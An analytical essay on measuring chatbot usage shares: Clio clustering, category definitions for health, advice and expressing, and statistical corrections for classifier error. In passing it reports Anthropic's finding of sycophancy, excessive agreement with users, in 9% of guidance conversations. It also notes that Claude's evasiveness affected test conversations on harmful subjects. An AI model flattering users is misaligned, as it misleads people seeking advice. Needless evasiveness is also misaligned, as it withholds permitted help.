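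Thousands of clusters are still too many to publish as a table, so the last step arranges them in a hierarchy. Clio embeds the cluster names and descriptions and sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges near-duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns every cluster to the best category and renames the categories to fit their contents. Clio repeats this until few enough categories remain. In Anthropic's illustration, 1,000 base clusters become 100 and then 10, so each level has $(10/1000)^{1/2} = 1/10$ as many clusters as the level below.

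The labels for the Jailbreak conversation fit it less well at higher levels of the hierarchy. Its base cluster was accurately described as advice on competitive gaming strategies and rankings. The next level added the business of sport, and the top level was "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", which is a poor description of a request for tactical advice. Clio assigns whole clusters to parent clusters, so one poor assignment moves every conversation in the cluster, and these errors don't average out as random errors would.

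### How accurate Clio was in 2024

Anthropic tested Clio on made-up conversations, so it already knew their topics. Researchers chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning. Claude then invented narrower subjects within each one and wrote 19,476 conversations about them, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them in the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from about 93% in Georgian to 95% in English. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to overlap between the subjects and part to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the test conversations and the labels.

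The 94% is good evidence that Clio can summarise conversations and form sensible small clusters. It is much weaker evidence about the top-level categories that Anthropic publishes, because the researchers gave Clio the 20 correct topics and asked it only to assign its clusters to them. With real conversations, Clio also has to invent the topics. Anthropic tested this too, but judged the results by eye. Most of the categories looked reasonable. However, Clio put a large part of the conversations about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", and many book discussions in a category about global politics and culture.

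The test was probably also easier than real use because Claude wrote each conversation to fit one subject, while real users move between subjects. Anthropic's staff read 100 randomly chosen real conversations and judged 93% of the summaries accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the requests. The staff also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that on average about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. If these two kinds of error are independent, about one ordinary conversation in ten had a faulty summary or a doubtful cluster.

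These results are two years old. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now several generations behind, and Anthropic said at the time that it planned to move Clio to newer models. Newer models would very likely write better summaries, but I expect that dividing a continuum into clusters will still be arbitrary, because the arbitrariness doesn't come from a lack of ability.

Anthropic's use of the method has also changed. The 2024 paper ruled out analysis by geography, while the Economic Index compares countries. More importantly, many of Anthropic's headline figures now come from the fixed questions behind its "primitives". Its method for producing them is much closer to OpenAI's than to the original Clio, and the 94% does not measure their accuracy.

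### Fixed lists against clusters

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (which shares its title with OpenAI's 2025 study), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used both methods on the same set of about 200,000 conversations, donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They classified each conversation using OpenAI's 24 labels. Then, separately for each country, they grouped the conversations into 500 small clusters and merged these into 36 to 53 topics.

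The largest topic in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English, with 7.2% of conversations. OpenAI's published figures would count it under writing and not show it separately. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella count it among the clusters that have no counterpart in OpenAI's list, but this overstates the difference, because translation is one of OpenAI's 24 detailed labels. Using that label, they also found that Pakistan had the highest share of translation. The clusters identified the two languages, but OpenAI could show most of the other information by publishing figures for its detailed labels.

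A fixed list of labels can miss topics such as religion. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that religious questions were among the main topics in Nigeria and Pakistan, but no combination of OpenAI's labels could have revealed this. The closest example in OpenAI's instructions is a sample message asking whether turkey bacon is halal, which OpenAI labels as cooking.

But clustering can also miss a topic. Religion did not appear as a theme in India or Brazil, but that doesn't show that people there don't ask about it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a Brazilian conversation that began with a verse of scripture and turned to the user's health and religious duties. Such conversations may be too few, or too mixed with other subjects, to form a cluster, in which case the algorithm spreads them across other topics. A classifier using a fixed list of labels that included religion would have counted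 them in all four countries.

Separate clusters also make comparison difficult. To compare the four countries, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had to sort the topics into ten broad themes by matching keywords in the topic names. They acknowledge that this loses information, since some names matched more than one theme. A theme's share then depends partly on how a model worded the cluster names.

The same problem arises when comparing months. For example, a run in January might produce a cluster for debugging Python with 6% of conversations, while a run in June splits the same activity into debugging data analysis and debugging websites, with 3% each. Anyone comparing the two lists would think that one use had disappeared and two new ones had appeared. Anthropic can avoid this by clustering several months together in a single run and then counting each cluster's conversations by date. When new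 data arrive, it must either cluster everything again, which may change the old figures, or assign the new conversations to the old clusters. The second option turns the clusters into a fixed list, which may miss new uses.

Fixed lists of categories make trends much easier to measure, because OpenAI can apply the same instructions to messages from July 2024 and September 2026. But a newer model may apply those instructions differently. To keep the series consistent, OpenAI would need to use one model for every month, or check that old and new models give the same labels to the same messages.

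As a compromise, Counts and colleagues at Microsoft ran a program on WildChat to discover what people asked for, combined the results with categories from Microsoft's product managers, and then kept the resulting list fixed. WildChat's users are not much like office workers, which weakens this approach. For example, when Anthropic ran Clio on WildChat, it found many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The product managers' categories probably help, but about 8% of the Copilot prompts were still labeled ambiguous or other.

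Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recommend that companies publish stable global categories alongside clusters for each country. I agree, and I think companies should also use the clusters to improve the global categories. If religion emerged as a cluster, OpenAI could add a label for it and reclassify messages from every month since July 2024. Version 3.0 of Signals covers 27 million messages. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, and at that rate processing 27 million items would cost roughly $13,000. Classifying a message differs from running Clio on a conversation, so this is only a rough guide, but cost is unlikely to stop a company from revising its categories.

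## How the definition of a category changes the result

A company has to decide where each category begins and ends, even if it revises its categories often. Moving a boundary can double a category's percentage without any change in the conversations.

### Health

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, which an opt-in panel of Americans shared with researchers. A language model read the user's side of each conversation and chose its main subject from a list of 28. Health and medicine was the most common, at 10.2% of conversations. For another report, a classifier checked every conversation for health content, counting emotional support as health, and found health content in 22%.

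Both figures come from the same panel, so differences between users are very unlikely to explain why the second is twice the first. Emotional support made up 20% of the health conversations in the second count, or 4.4% of all conversations, so it explains at most 4.4 of the 11.8 points between the two figures. The rest comes from conversations that the second classifier labeled as health and the first put under another subject. A request to plan a week of dinners for a diabetic father is a likely example, since its main subject could easily be food.

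Rutgers University also reports that a quarter of the conversations in the wider count are questions about a symptom or condition, so the same data yield at least four figures.

| What counts as health | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Questions about a symptom or condition | About 5.5% |
| Health as the main subject | 10.2% |
| Any health content except emotional support | About 17.6% |
| Any health content | 22% |

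Someone worried about chatbots replacing doctors should probably look at the first row, although the last would make a better headline.

Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports from an OpenAI study that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care. That is half the Rutgers figure for main subjects, but OpenAI counted messages and Rutgers counted conversations, so the gap doesn't show that Americans ask about health twice as often as everyone else. "Health care" also covers different questions from "health and medicine". OpenAI's study includes requests for help with medical bills and insurance denials, and it may leave out some diet and fitness questions that another classifier would accept.

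Counting people makes health look much more common. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, OpenAI found that one in four regular users sends a health-care prompt each week. Over the whole study, 49% of people in the Rutgers panel had at least one conversation with health as its main or secondary subject. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if a quarter of users ask in any given week, well over half should ask at some point in a year, unless the same people ask every week. The Rutgers panel may include more light users, or its classifier may be stricter.

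The topics in OpenAI Signals don't isolate health, because the label closest to it also covers fitness, beauty and self-care. OpenAI gives doing one's eyebrows as an example of that label, but puts a question about breakthroughs in cancer research under specific facts. Emotional support can fall under different published topics depending on whether the person asks for tips. "Give me tips for reducing stress" counts as health, which is part of practical guidance, while "Im feeling worried" counts as personal reflection, which is part of self-expression.

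### Life advice and personal guidance

*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 29 November 2026 on an internal document that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper. The document put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) gives the same figures.

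Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found a rate of about 6% for Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic may have counted different things, so the figures don't establish that ChatGPT users ask for advice two and a half times as often as Claude users.

Anthropic's fairly narrow definition counts conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their personal lives, for example "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?". It excludes requests for objective information or general opinions. If someone is deciding whether to take a job in Leeds, the definition therefore counts "Should I take the job?" but not "What is it like to live in Leeds?".

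OpenAI has not published the document, and Faisal's account does not define life advice, but one detail in the account suggests that OpenAI's category is broader than Anthropic's. An OpenAI team that reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice warned that it gave definite answers to questions such as "Will he love me again?". A user who asks this wants a prediction rather than a course of action, so Anthropic's classifier might well exclude the question. This is weak evidence, because the team may have chosen its examples without using the classifier behind the 15%.

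The companies may also have calculated their percentages from different totals. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. People asked for guidance in 37,657 of these, or 5.9%. The filter reduces the weight of people who use Claude all day. If those people mostly write code, the filter raised the share of guidance, and the share without it would be even further below OpenAI's 15%.

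Most of the difference between the companies is in conversations about other people. These make up nearly half of the 15%, or about 7% of all ChatGPT conversations. On Claude, relationships make up only 12% of guidance, or about 0.7% of the conversations Anthropic counted.

| Share of all conversations | ChatGPT, life advice | Claude, personal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships or interpersonal problems | About 7% | About 0.7% |
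| Everything else | About 8% | About 5.2% |
| Total | About 15% | About 5.9% |

The figures in the first row differ by a factor of ten, and those in the second by only about one and a half. Some of the first difference probably comes from how the companies divide advice into subjects. Anthropic files each conversation under its most prominent subject and has separate categories for careers and parenting, so a question about an unbearable manager may count as career guidance at Anthropic and as an interpersonal problem at OpenAI. Anthropic has also used "interpersonal" more loosely. In an earlier Anthropic study quoted in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), people seeking "interpersonal advice" were often working out their next career move.

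However, this can't explain the whole difference. If every career question on Claude also counted as interpersonal, the share would rise from 0.7% to about 2.2%, still less than a third of OpenAI's figure. Either OpenAI counts a lot of talk about relationships that Anthropic would not count as a request for guidance, or ChatGPT users bring up many more relationship problems, and probably both are true.

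Heavier private use of ChatGPT could explain part of the 9-point gap between the companies. About 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal in February 2026. If nearly all guidance conversations were personal, they made up about 14% of personal conversations (5.9 divided by 42). In September 2026, 67.8% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. If people asked for guidance in 14% of these too, guidance would make up about 9.5% of all ChatGPT messages. By this rough calculation, heavier private use would explain 3.6 of the 9 points. That estimate is probably too high, because the 67.8% includes homework. The other five or six points come from wording, or from ChatGPT users asking for more advice within their private conversations, and the two can't be separated using the published figures.

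A researcher with a collection of ChatGPT conversations could separate them by applying Anthropic's definition, which is public. If $p$ is the percentage that meets it, then

$$15 - 6 = (15 - p) + (p - 6)$$

The first bracket is the effect of wording and the second is the effect of different users. If $p$ were 9, for example, wording would account for six of the nine points and users for three. Applying OpenAI's definition to Claude conversations might divide the nine points differently, because a broader definition can add more conversations from one population than from the other. Outsiders can't run that test without OpenAI's wording.

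Anthropic's own studies do not form a trend either. The earlier study measured what it called "affective use", which included support and companionship as well as advice, so its result and the 6% from 2026 cover different categories with some overlap.

### Expressing

OpenAI classifies a message as "expressing" only if it is neither "asking" nor "doing". A message that just says thanks therefore counts as expressing, but three paragraphs about a divorce count as asking if they end by asking whether to call a lawyer.

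Roy Chowdhury and Garimella changed this definition in their study of four countries. They defined expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and added an "other" category for messages that fit nowhere else. They found that expressing rose over three years from a few percent of conversations to about a fifth or more in every country.

OpenAI's 2025 study found an expressing share of 11%. Because the definitions differ, the higher share here doesn't show that expressing has nearly doubled or is twice as common in these countries. The new definition can exclude thanks and greetings and add messages that combine a feeling with a request. If these two groups of messages change at different rates, the two definitions can even give trends in opposite directions. The shares in this example are invented.

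| Kind of message | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks and greetings | 7% | 4% |
| Feelings without a request | 3% | 4% |
| Feelings with a request | 3% | 12% |
| **Expressing under OpenAI's definition** | **10%** | **8%** |
| **Expressing under the new definition** | **6%** | **16%** |

OpenAI's definition includes the first two kinds of message, and the new definition includes the second and third. People became much more open about their feelings here, but OpenAI's measure fell because they expressed them while asking for something.

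The third row matters in practice. One of the researchers read 100 expressive conversations from each country and found that nearly all of them also contained a request. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does, and another described a long-distance relationship before asking whether the age gap would be acceptable in India. The requests were about the feelings or circumstances the users described, so a classifier that must choose one intent has to ignore part of the message.

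People and the classifier resolved this conflict differently. In a check on 194 conversations, the classifier found 78% of those that a human reader labelled expressing. But the reader agreed with only 35% of the classifier's expressing labels, and had usually labelled the other conversations asking or doing. At those rates, the classifier labels about 2.2 times as many conversations expressing as the reader would (0.78 divided by 0.35), so if it put a fifth of conversations in that category, the reader would put about 9% there. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat their shares as upper bounds.

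The new definition didn't remove all the small talk either. Greetings are among the largest groups of expressive conversations in Nigeria, and questions about the meaning of words are among the largest in India. This may be because the definition includes the word "statements." For example, someone who has asked for a translation might paste in the next sentence without repeating the request, and the pasted sentence could look like a statement.

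The two studies also use different units. OpenAI reports a share of messages, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labelled every user message and gave each conversation its most common label. If a user asks about a headache and then answers three of the chatbot's questions in separate messages, the answers are statements and outnumber the request, so the whole conversation could be labelled "expressing". As chatbots ask more questions, the measured share of "expressing" conversations would rise even if users were no more emotional than before.

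Among 449 people with long histories in the four countries, the average share of expressing was 13.7 percentage points higher in their last three active months than in their first three, and it rose for 81% of them. This is good evidence that something changed, because the arrival of different users can't explain the rise. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't tell whether people had learned that giving context gets better answers or whether the chatbot was prompting them to say more. The long answers and pasted sentences could also explain the rise.

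Before comparing this trend with OpenAI's, researchers should classify the same messages from an early and a late month using both sets of instructions. If both measures rise by about the same amount, the change of definition has little effect on the comparison. If only the measure using the new definition rises, people have probably started adding more about themselves to their requests, and OpenAI counts those messages as asking or doing.

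### Rules for counting a mixed conversation

Health, advice and feelings are hard to count because they often come up in conversations about something else. For example, a user might ask whether a three-week cough is serious, then ask what an inhaler does. Next she asks the chatbot to write a message to her boss about sick leave, then asks for a shorter version. Finally, she writes that she is frightened. How much this conversation adds to the total for health depends on the rule used to count it.

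| Rule | What counts as health |
|---|---|
| Label every message | Two messages out of five |
| Label only the final message | Nothing |
| Choose the main subject | The whole conversation or none of it |
| Label every subject present | The whole conversation, which also counts as writing |

OpenAI's instruction to go by the last message works more like the first rule than the second. OpenAI samples individual messages, and the last message in the transcript is presumably the sampled one, with the earlier messages as context. Over a large sample, the two health questions would be drawn as often as any other two messages. If a company sampled whole conversations and labelled only the final message, it would count many thank-you messages and very few questions about coughs.

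Labelling only the beginning of a conversation can miss topics that come up later. To save money, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella assigned OpenAI's topics to each conversation based on its first five exchanges. That is enough to catch a user who starts by asking about a cough, but it would miss one who spends an hour on a spreadsheet before mentioning that he can't sleep. Rutgers University classified the main subject using only the user's messages, so that a chatbot's unprompted advice to see a doctor wouldn't cause a conversation to be labelled as being about health.

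Giving each conversation several labels instead of one raises the measured share of some subjects more than others. Let $a$ be the share of conversations in which a subject is the main one, and $b$ the share in which it appears but is not the main one. A single label measures $a$, and multiple labels measure $a + b$. Suppose programming has $a = 10\%$ and $b = 2\%$, while health has $a = 7\%$ and $b = 9\%$. Programming leads by 10% to 7% with single labels, and health leads by 16% to 12% with multiple labels. Both rankings are correct, but a reader who sees only the single-label ranking will underestimate how often health comes up.

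If each conversation gets a single label, the shares add up to 100%, so a reader can see how total use divides. But each category's share then depends on which other categories are on the list. If a company added a label for emotional support, the share for health would probably fall even though nobody had changed their behaviour. With multiple labels, the classifier can answer a separate yes-or-no question for each category, so adding a category doesn't change the other shares. The shares then add up to more than 100%, and a total of 180% means that the average conversation has 1.8 labels.

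Anthropic's study of guidance combines the two methods. The classifier first decides whether a conversation asks for guidance, and each one that does then gets one of nine subjects. A woman who asks whether she can afford to leave her husband counts once, under either relationships or finance. How Anthropic divides the subjects therefore doesn't affect the 6% figure for guidance as a whole, but the 12% figure for relationships leaves out conversations that were partly about a relationship but mainly about something else.

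Some conversations fit no category, and classifiers handle them differently. OpenAI's work classifier must still assign them a label, even if it is a guess, while its topic classifier can label them "unclear" or "other". The published data combine those two labels, although an unintelligible message is different from a clear request that no category covers. Rutgers also puts both kinds into one group. If the combined group grows, readers can't tell whether users have become vaguer or the list of categories has become outdated.

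Dropping conversations that can't be assigned to a category raises every category's share. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could assign 91–95% of conversations in each country to a cluster and excluded the rest from that part of the analysis. Health was the largest cluster in Brazil, at 9.2% of the clustered conversations. If 8% of Brazilian conversations were excluded, the health cluster would be about 8.5% of the full total. The effect is small here, but it would be large for a company that dropped a third of its sample as unclear.

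### Broad and narrow categories

Broad categories are better for following a trend over several years. If a new version of a classifier moved 1% of all messages from one category to another, a category with 28% of messages would fall to 27%, which few people would notice. A category with 2% would lose half its size, which would look like a sharp drop in use. Broad categories can also absorb new uses without a change to the list, and they make it easier to compare countries.

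Broad categories hide changes inside them. Practical guidance's share of ChatGPT messages rose by two percentage points between July 2024 and September 2026. That could happen if almost nothing changed within the category, or if tutoring fell by five points while health questions rose by seven, and the difference would matter to teachers and doctors.

In the Brazilian data, health was 9.2% of conversations as a single cluster but 17.3% as a broad theme, because the theme combined every cluster whose name matched a health keyword. In India, the same step raised the share only from 8.0% to 10.1%. Brazilian users may ask more varied questions about health, or the clustering may have divided their conversations into more pieces. As a result, the two countries look almost alike when compared by their largest clusters, but Brazil's share is much higher when compared by theme.

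Narrow categories are more useful when someone has to act on the result. Anthropic looked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in guidance conversations and found it in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic therefore wrote training examples about relationships, a choice it could not have based on the overall rate alone.

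Narrower figures let readers redraw a category's boundary for themselves. Rutgers University puts politics, government and law at 7.8% of ChatGPT conversations, while Anthropic found politics, public policy or social issues in 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai. Rutgers also reports that 53% of its political conversations were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% about society at large. Conversations about society at large therefore come to about 3.4% of the total, well below Anthropic's figure. This breakdown gives readers a reason to doubt what the totals suggest, that ChatGPT users are more political. It doesn't show the reverse, because Anthropic's category may include some personal matters too.

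For most purposes a company should label narrowly and publish the narrow shares along with fixed broad totals, because readers can't split a broad share into its parts. They can add narrow shares together, but only if each conversation has a single label. With multiple labels, a conversation about the cost of an operation would count under both health and money, and adding the two shares would count it twice. The company then has to calculate and publish the combined total itself.

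## How classifier error changes a percentage

Even after a company defines "work", its classifier will mislabel some messages. False positives and false negatives cancel out only by luck. The resulting error in the percentage depends on the true share of work messages and on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

### From the true share to the measured share

A message can end up under work in two ways. Either it is about work and the classifier finds it, or it is about something else and the classifier wrongly includes it. If $p$ is the true share and $m$ the measured share, then

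$$m = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 messages are about work, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. It correctly labels 270 of the 300 as work and wrongly labels 70 of the other 700 as work, for a total of 340 messages, or 34% instead of the true 30%. The estimate is too high because the classifier mislabels 10% of each group, and the non-work group is larger.

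With this classifier the errors would cancel if exactly half of all messages were about work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general balance point:

$$p^* = \frac{1 - \text{specificity}}{(1 - \text{specificity}) + (1 - \text{sensitivity})}$$

The measured share is too high when the true share is below $p^*$ and too low when the true share is above it. Lee and colleagues write about language models that grade other models' answers as correct or incorrect, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no label.

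If the company then switches to a newer model with a specificity of 0.95, the model still finds 270 of the 300 work messages but wrongly adds only 35 others, so the measured share is 30.5%. This is closer to the true 30%, but the published series would show work falling by 3.5 points even though users' behavior had not changed.

Real changes, meanwhile, come out too small. The formula can be rearranged as

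$$m = (1 - \text{specificity}) + J p, \qquad J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the messages. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, $J$ is 0.80, so if the true share drops by 10 points, from 30% to 20%, the measured share drops by only 8, from 34% to 26%.

The same arithmetic can test whether drift between classifiers might explain a published trend. Since July 2024, ChatGPT's measured work share has fallen by 19 points to 32.2%. If sensitivity and specificity had been 0.90 throughout (OpenAI's real rates may be quite different), the true share would have fallen from 52% to about 28%, or 24 points instead of 19. For drift to explain the whole fall, with the true share staying at 52%, the classifier used for September 2026 would have to miss at least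 38% of work messages, even if it never labelled other messages as work. It is hard to believe that a newer model would miss so many, so drift is very unlikely to be the main cause. Drift could, however, explain the rise in practical guidance, which was only two points. A loss of less than three points of specificity would be enough to produce it.

### Correcting the measured share

If a company knows its error rates, it can solve the formula for the true share:

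$$\hat{p} = \frac{m + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It gives (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 30% for the older classifier and (0.305 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 30% for the newer one, so the false fall from 34% to 30.5% disappears.

The false fall disappears only because the calculation used the new model's error rates. With the old rates, the company would have published (0.305 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 25.6%. The false fall would be 4.4 points, larger than if the company had corrected nothing.

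A classifier with several topics needs more than two error rates. If $M_{ij}$ is the fraction of messages truly on topic $i$ that the classifier puts under topic $j$, the measured share of topic $j$ is

$$m_j = \sum_i M_{ij}\, p_i$$

and the company has to solve these equations together. For OpenAI's seven published topics that means estimating 42 error rates, and for its 24 detailed labels 552. Many of them are surely close to zero. Few people would mistake a recipe for a Python error. But the rates for neighbouring topics matter. If a classifier put 10% of practical guidance under seeking information and 5% of seeking information under practical guidance, true shares of 28% and 20% would come out as 26.2% and 21.8%, and almost half of the gap between the two topics would be gone.

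### Estimating the error rates

To find the error rates, people label a sample of messages without seeing the classifier's labels, and the company compares the two sets. A typical sample of 1,000 messages from the example above would look like this.

| | Classifier: work | Classifier: not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: work** | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| **People: not work** | 70 | 630 | 700 |
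| **Total** | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity (270/300) and specificity (630/700) are estimated from 1,000 human labels, so the corrected share is also uncertain. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues, its 95% margin of error is about 2.3 points with these labels and would be about 5.2 points with 200. The margin from sampling a million messages is only 0.1 points. Once a company has a million messages, it can therefore improve accuracy much more by adding a few hundred human labels than by adding more messages.

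A couple of hundred labels can be enough to reveal a bad classifier. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a classifier with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 gives a share of 30%. Its false positives would produce that figure even if the true share were zero. About 200 labelled examples narrow the corrected estimate to a range of less than 10 percentage points.

Someone has to read those examples, which is a problem for a company that promises not to read its users' chats. According to OpenAI's documentation for version 1.0 of Signals, researchers did not view raw message text. A company with this rule has to validate its classifier on other conversations, such as WildChat or chats from users who agreed to have them read, and these may be easier or harder to label than its own logs. Anthropic did let staff read 100 real conversations when it tested Clio.

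A larger problem is that the people who check the classifier also make mistakes, or disagree about the right label. Suppose a perfect classifier labels 30% of messages as work, and the company checks it against a person who gets 10% of each kind wrong. That person labels 34% of messages as work. Only 27 of every 34 of these are about work, so the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 0.79, and its specificity about 0.95. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with these rates changes the classifier's correct 30% to the person's incorrect 34%.

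The correction can therefore at best recover the share that human labellers would have found if they had read every message. Lee and colleagues assume that labellers agree or that some agreed procedure has resolved their disagreements. Having several people label each message and taking the majority answer removes careless mistakes, but it doesn't help when the text lacks the answer. Five people who read the letter to the landlord would probably all guess that it is private, and they would be wrong about the shopkeeper. To measure that kind of error, a company would have to ask some of its users, soon after they send a message, whether it was for work.

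### What kappa shows

Studies of chat logs more often publish kappa than sensitivity and specificity. If $A$ is the fraction of messages on which two labellers agree and $E$ the fraction on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

In the table above, people and the classifier agree on 900 of the 1,000 messages, so $A$ is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.34 + 0.70 × 0.66 = 0.564, which makes kappa about 0.77.

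Kappa is useful for comparing a classifier with people. In Tomlinson and colleagues' check on Bing Copilot conversations, the model agreed with people somewhat less than people agreed with each other. But people agreed so little that much of the disagreement must come from the task itself, and a better model could not remove all of it.

You can't tell from kappa whether a percentage is too high or too low. The three classifiers below each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 messages, 300 of which are about work.

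| Mistakes | Measured share of work | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 other messages wrongly added | 40% | 0.78 |
| 50 wrongly added and 50 missed | 30% | 0.76 |
| 100 work messages missed | 20% | 0.74 |

The classifiers have nearly the same kappa, but the shares they measure range from 20% to 40%. The classifier with the highest kappa overstates the share of work by a third, while one with a lower kappa gets it exactly right. A reader who knew only that kappa was "about 0.75" could not correct any of these shares.

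Kappa also depends on how common the category is. A classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a kappa of 0.77 when the true share is 30% but only 0.43 when it is 5%. The same error rates make results for rare categories much less reliable. It therefore makes little sense to compare the kappa of a broad category in one study with that of a narrow category in another, or to treat any kappa above 0.6 as good enough.

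Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's check of the "expressing" label against a human reader is more useful than a kappa, because we can calculate the false positive rate from it and the measured share. The reader agreed with only 35% of the conversations the classifier labeled "expressing", so a measured share of 20% includes 7 percentage points of correct labels and 13 of incorrect ones. Those 13 points come from the roughly 91% of conversations that the reader would not call expressing, so the false positive rate is about 14%.

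### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative to Rogan-Gladen doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. Prediction-powered inference measures how far the classifier's share is from the human share in the validation sample, and subtracts that difference from the share in the full logs. If $k$ is the number of validated messages, $\hat{y}_j$ is the classifier's label for message $j$ (1 for work, 0 for not) and $y_j$ is the human label, then

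$$\hat{p} = m - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\hat{y}_j - y_j)$$

In the sample of 1,000, the classifier labels 34% of messages as work, while people label 30% as work. A company would therefore subtract 4 points from the measured share for the whole million.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this method is more precise than Rogan-Gladen. They also study a version that adjusts how much weight the classifier's labels get. It starts from the human share in the validation sample, $\bar{y}$, and adds only part of the difference between the classifier's share in the logs and its share in the validation sample, $m_{\text{val}}$:

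$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(m - m_{\text{val}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the classifier. The best value depends on how well the classifier's labels predict the human labels.

The margins of error below come from the formulas in Chen and colleagues, for a true share of 30%, a million classified messages and 1,000 human labels. Sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 for the good classifier and both 0.60 for the weak one.

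| Method | Good classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.8 points | ±2.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.3 points | ±15.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.9 points | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best $\lambda$ | ±1.8 points | ±2.8 points |

Even with the good classifier, a million machine labels improve on a thousand human ones by only about one point, because the human labels are still needed to estimate how often the classifier is wrong. For a single worldwide percentage, a company could do nearly as well by having people read a thousand messages and publishing the result. The classifier is more useful for comparing months or countries, where labelling a new thousand messages for each one would be expensive. Companies are also most tempted to reuse old error rates in these comparisons.

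### When the corrections fail

The Rogan-Gladen correction is almost useless with a weak classifier because it divides by $J$. The weak classifier in the table has a $J of only 0.20, so the correction makes every error in the estimated rates five times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking $J$ before trusting any corrected figure. When $J$ is low, Fiedler argues, it is often better to be more cautious about every estimate than to switch to another method. Tuned prediction-powered inference works better with a weak classifier, but only because its tuning gives the classifier's labels little or no weight.

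Corrections also go wrong when the error rates differ between groups. In an invented example, 32% of English messages and 30% of Hindi messages are about work, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 in English and 0.80 in Hindi.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 32% | 30% |
| Measured share | 35.6% | 38% |
| Corrected with the English error rates | 32% | 35% |

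English speakers actually ask about work slightly more often, but the measured shares suggest the opposite, and the correction widens this false gap from 2.4 percentage points to 3. A company could easily make this error if it validates its classifier only in English and publishes figures for 150 countries.

Fiedler found a real case in which two language models graded answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to questions from the test collection MMLU-Pro. On biology questions, one grader had a $J$ of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. In Fiedler's simulations, too, the shared correction did worse than no correction once the two values of $J$ were 0.3 apart. This case involved biology answers rather than chat messages, and a gap that large may be unusual.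 It is not known how much $J$ varies between languages for usage classifiers. Clio's accuracy hardly varied by language in Anthropic's test, but that test used conversations invented by Claude, which probably had much less language mixing and misspelling than real ones.

When error rates differ by language, a change in the mix of languages can also change the overall measured share. If the true share were 30% in both languages and English fell from 60% to 40% of messages, the measured share would rise from 35.6% to 36.4%. The effect is small even for this large a shift, so it matters mainly for categories whose share changes by only a point or two.

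The methods differ most when the validation sample is unlike the logs. Prediction-powered inference assumes that people labelled a random sample of the logs. Suppose they instead labelled a different collection of conversations, in which half the messages are about work. At sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, false positives and false negatives cancel in that collection, so the classifier's share equals the human share and prediction-powered inference leaves the 34% for the company's logs unchanged. Rogan-Gladen still returns 30%, because sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets of conversations. Lee and colleagues count this as its main advantage, and the method suits companies that can't let anyone read their logs.

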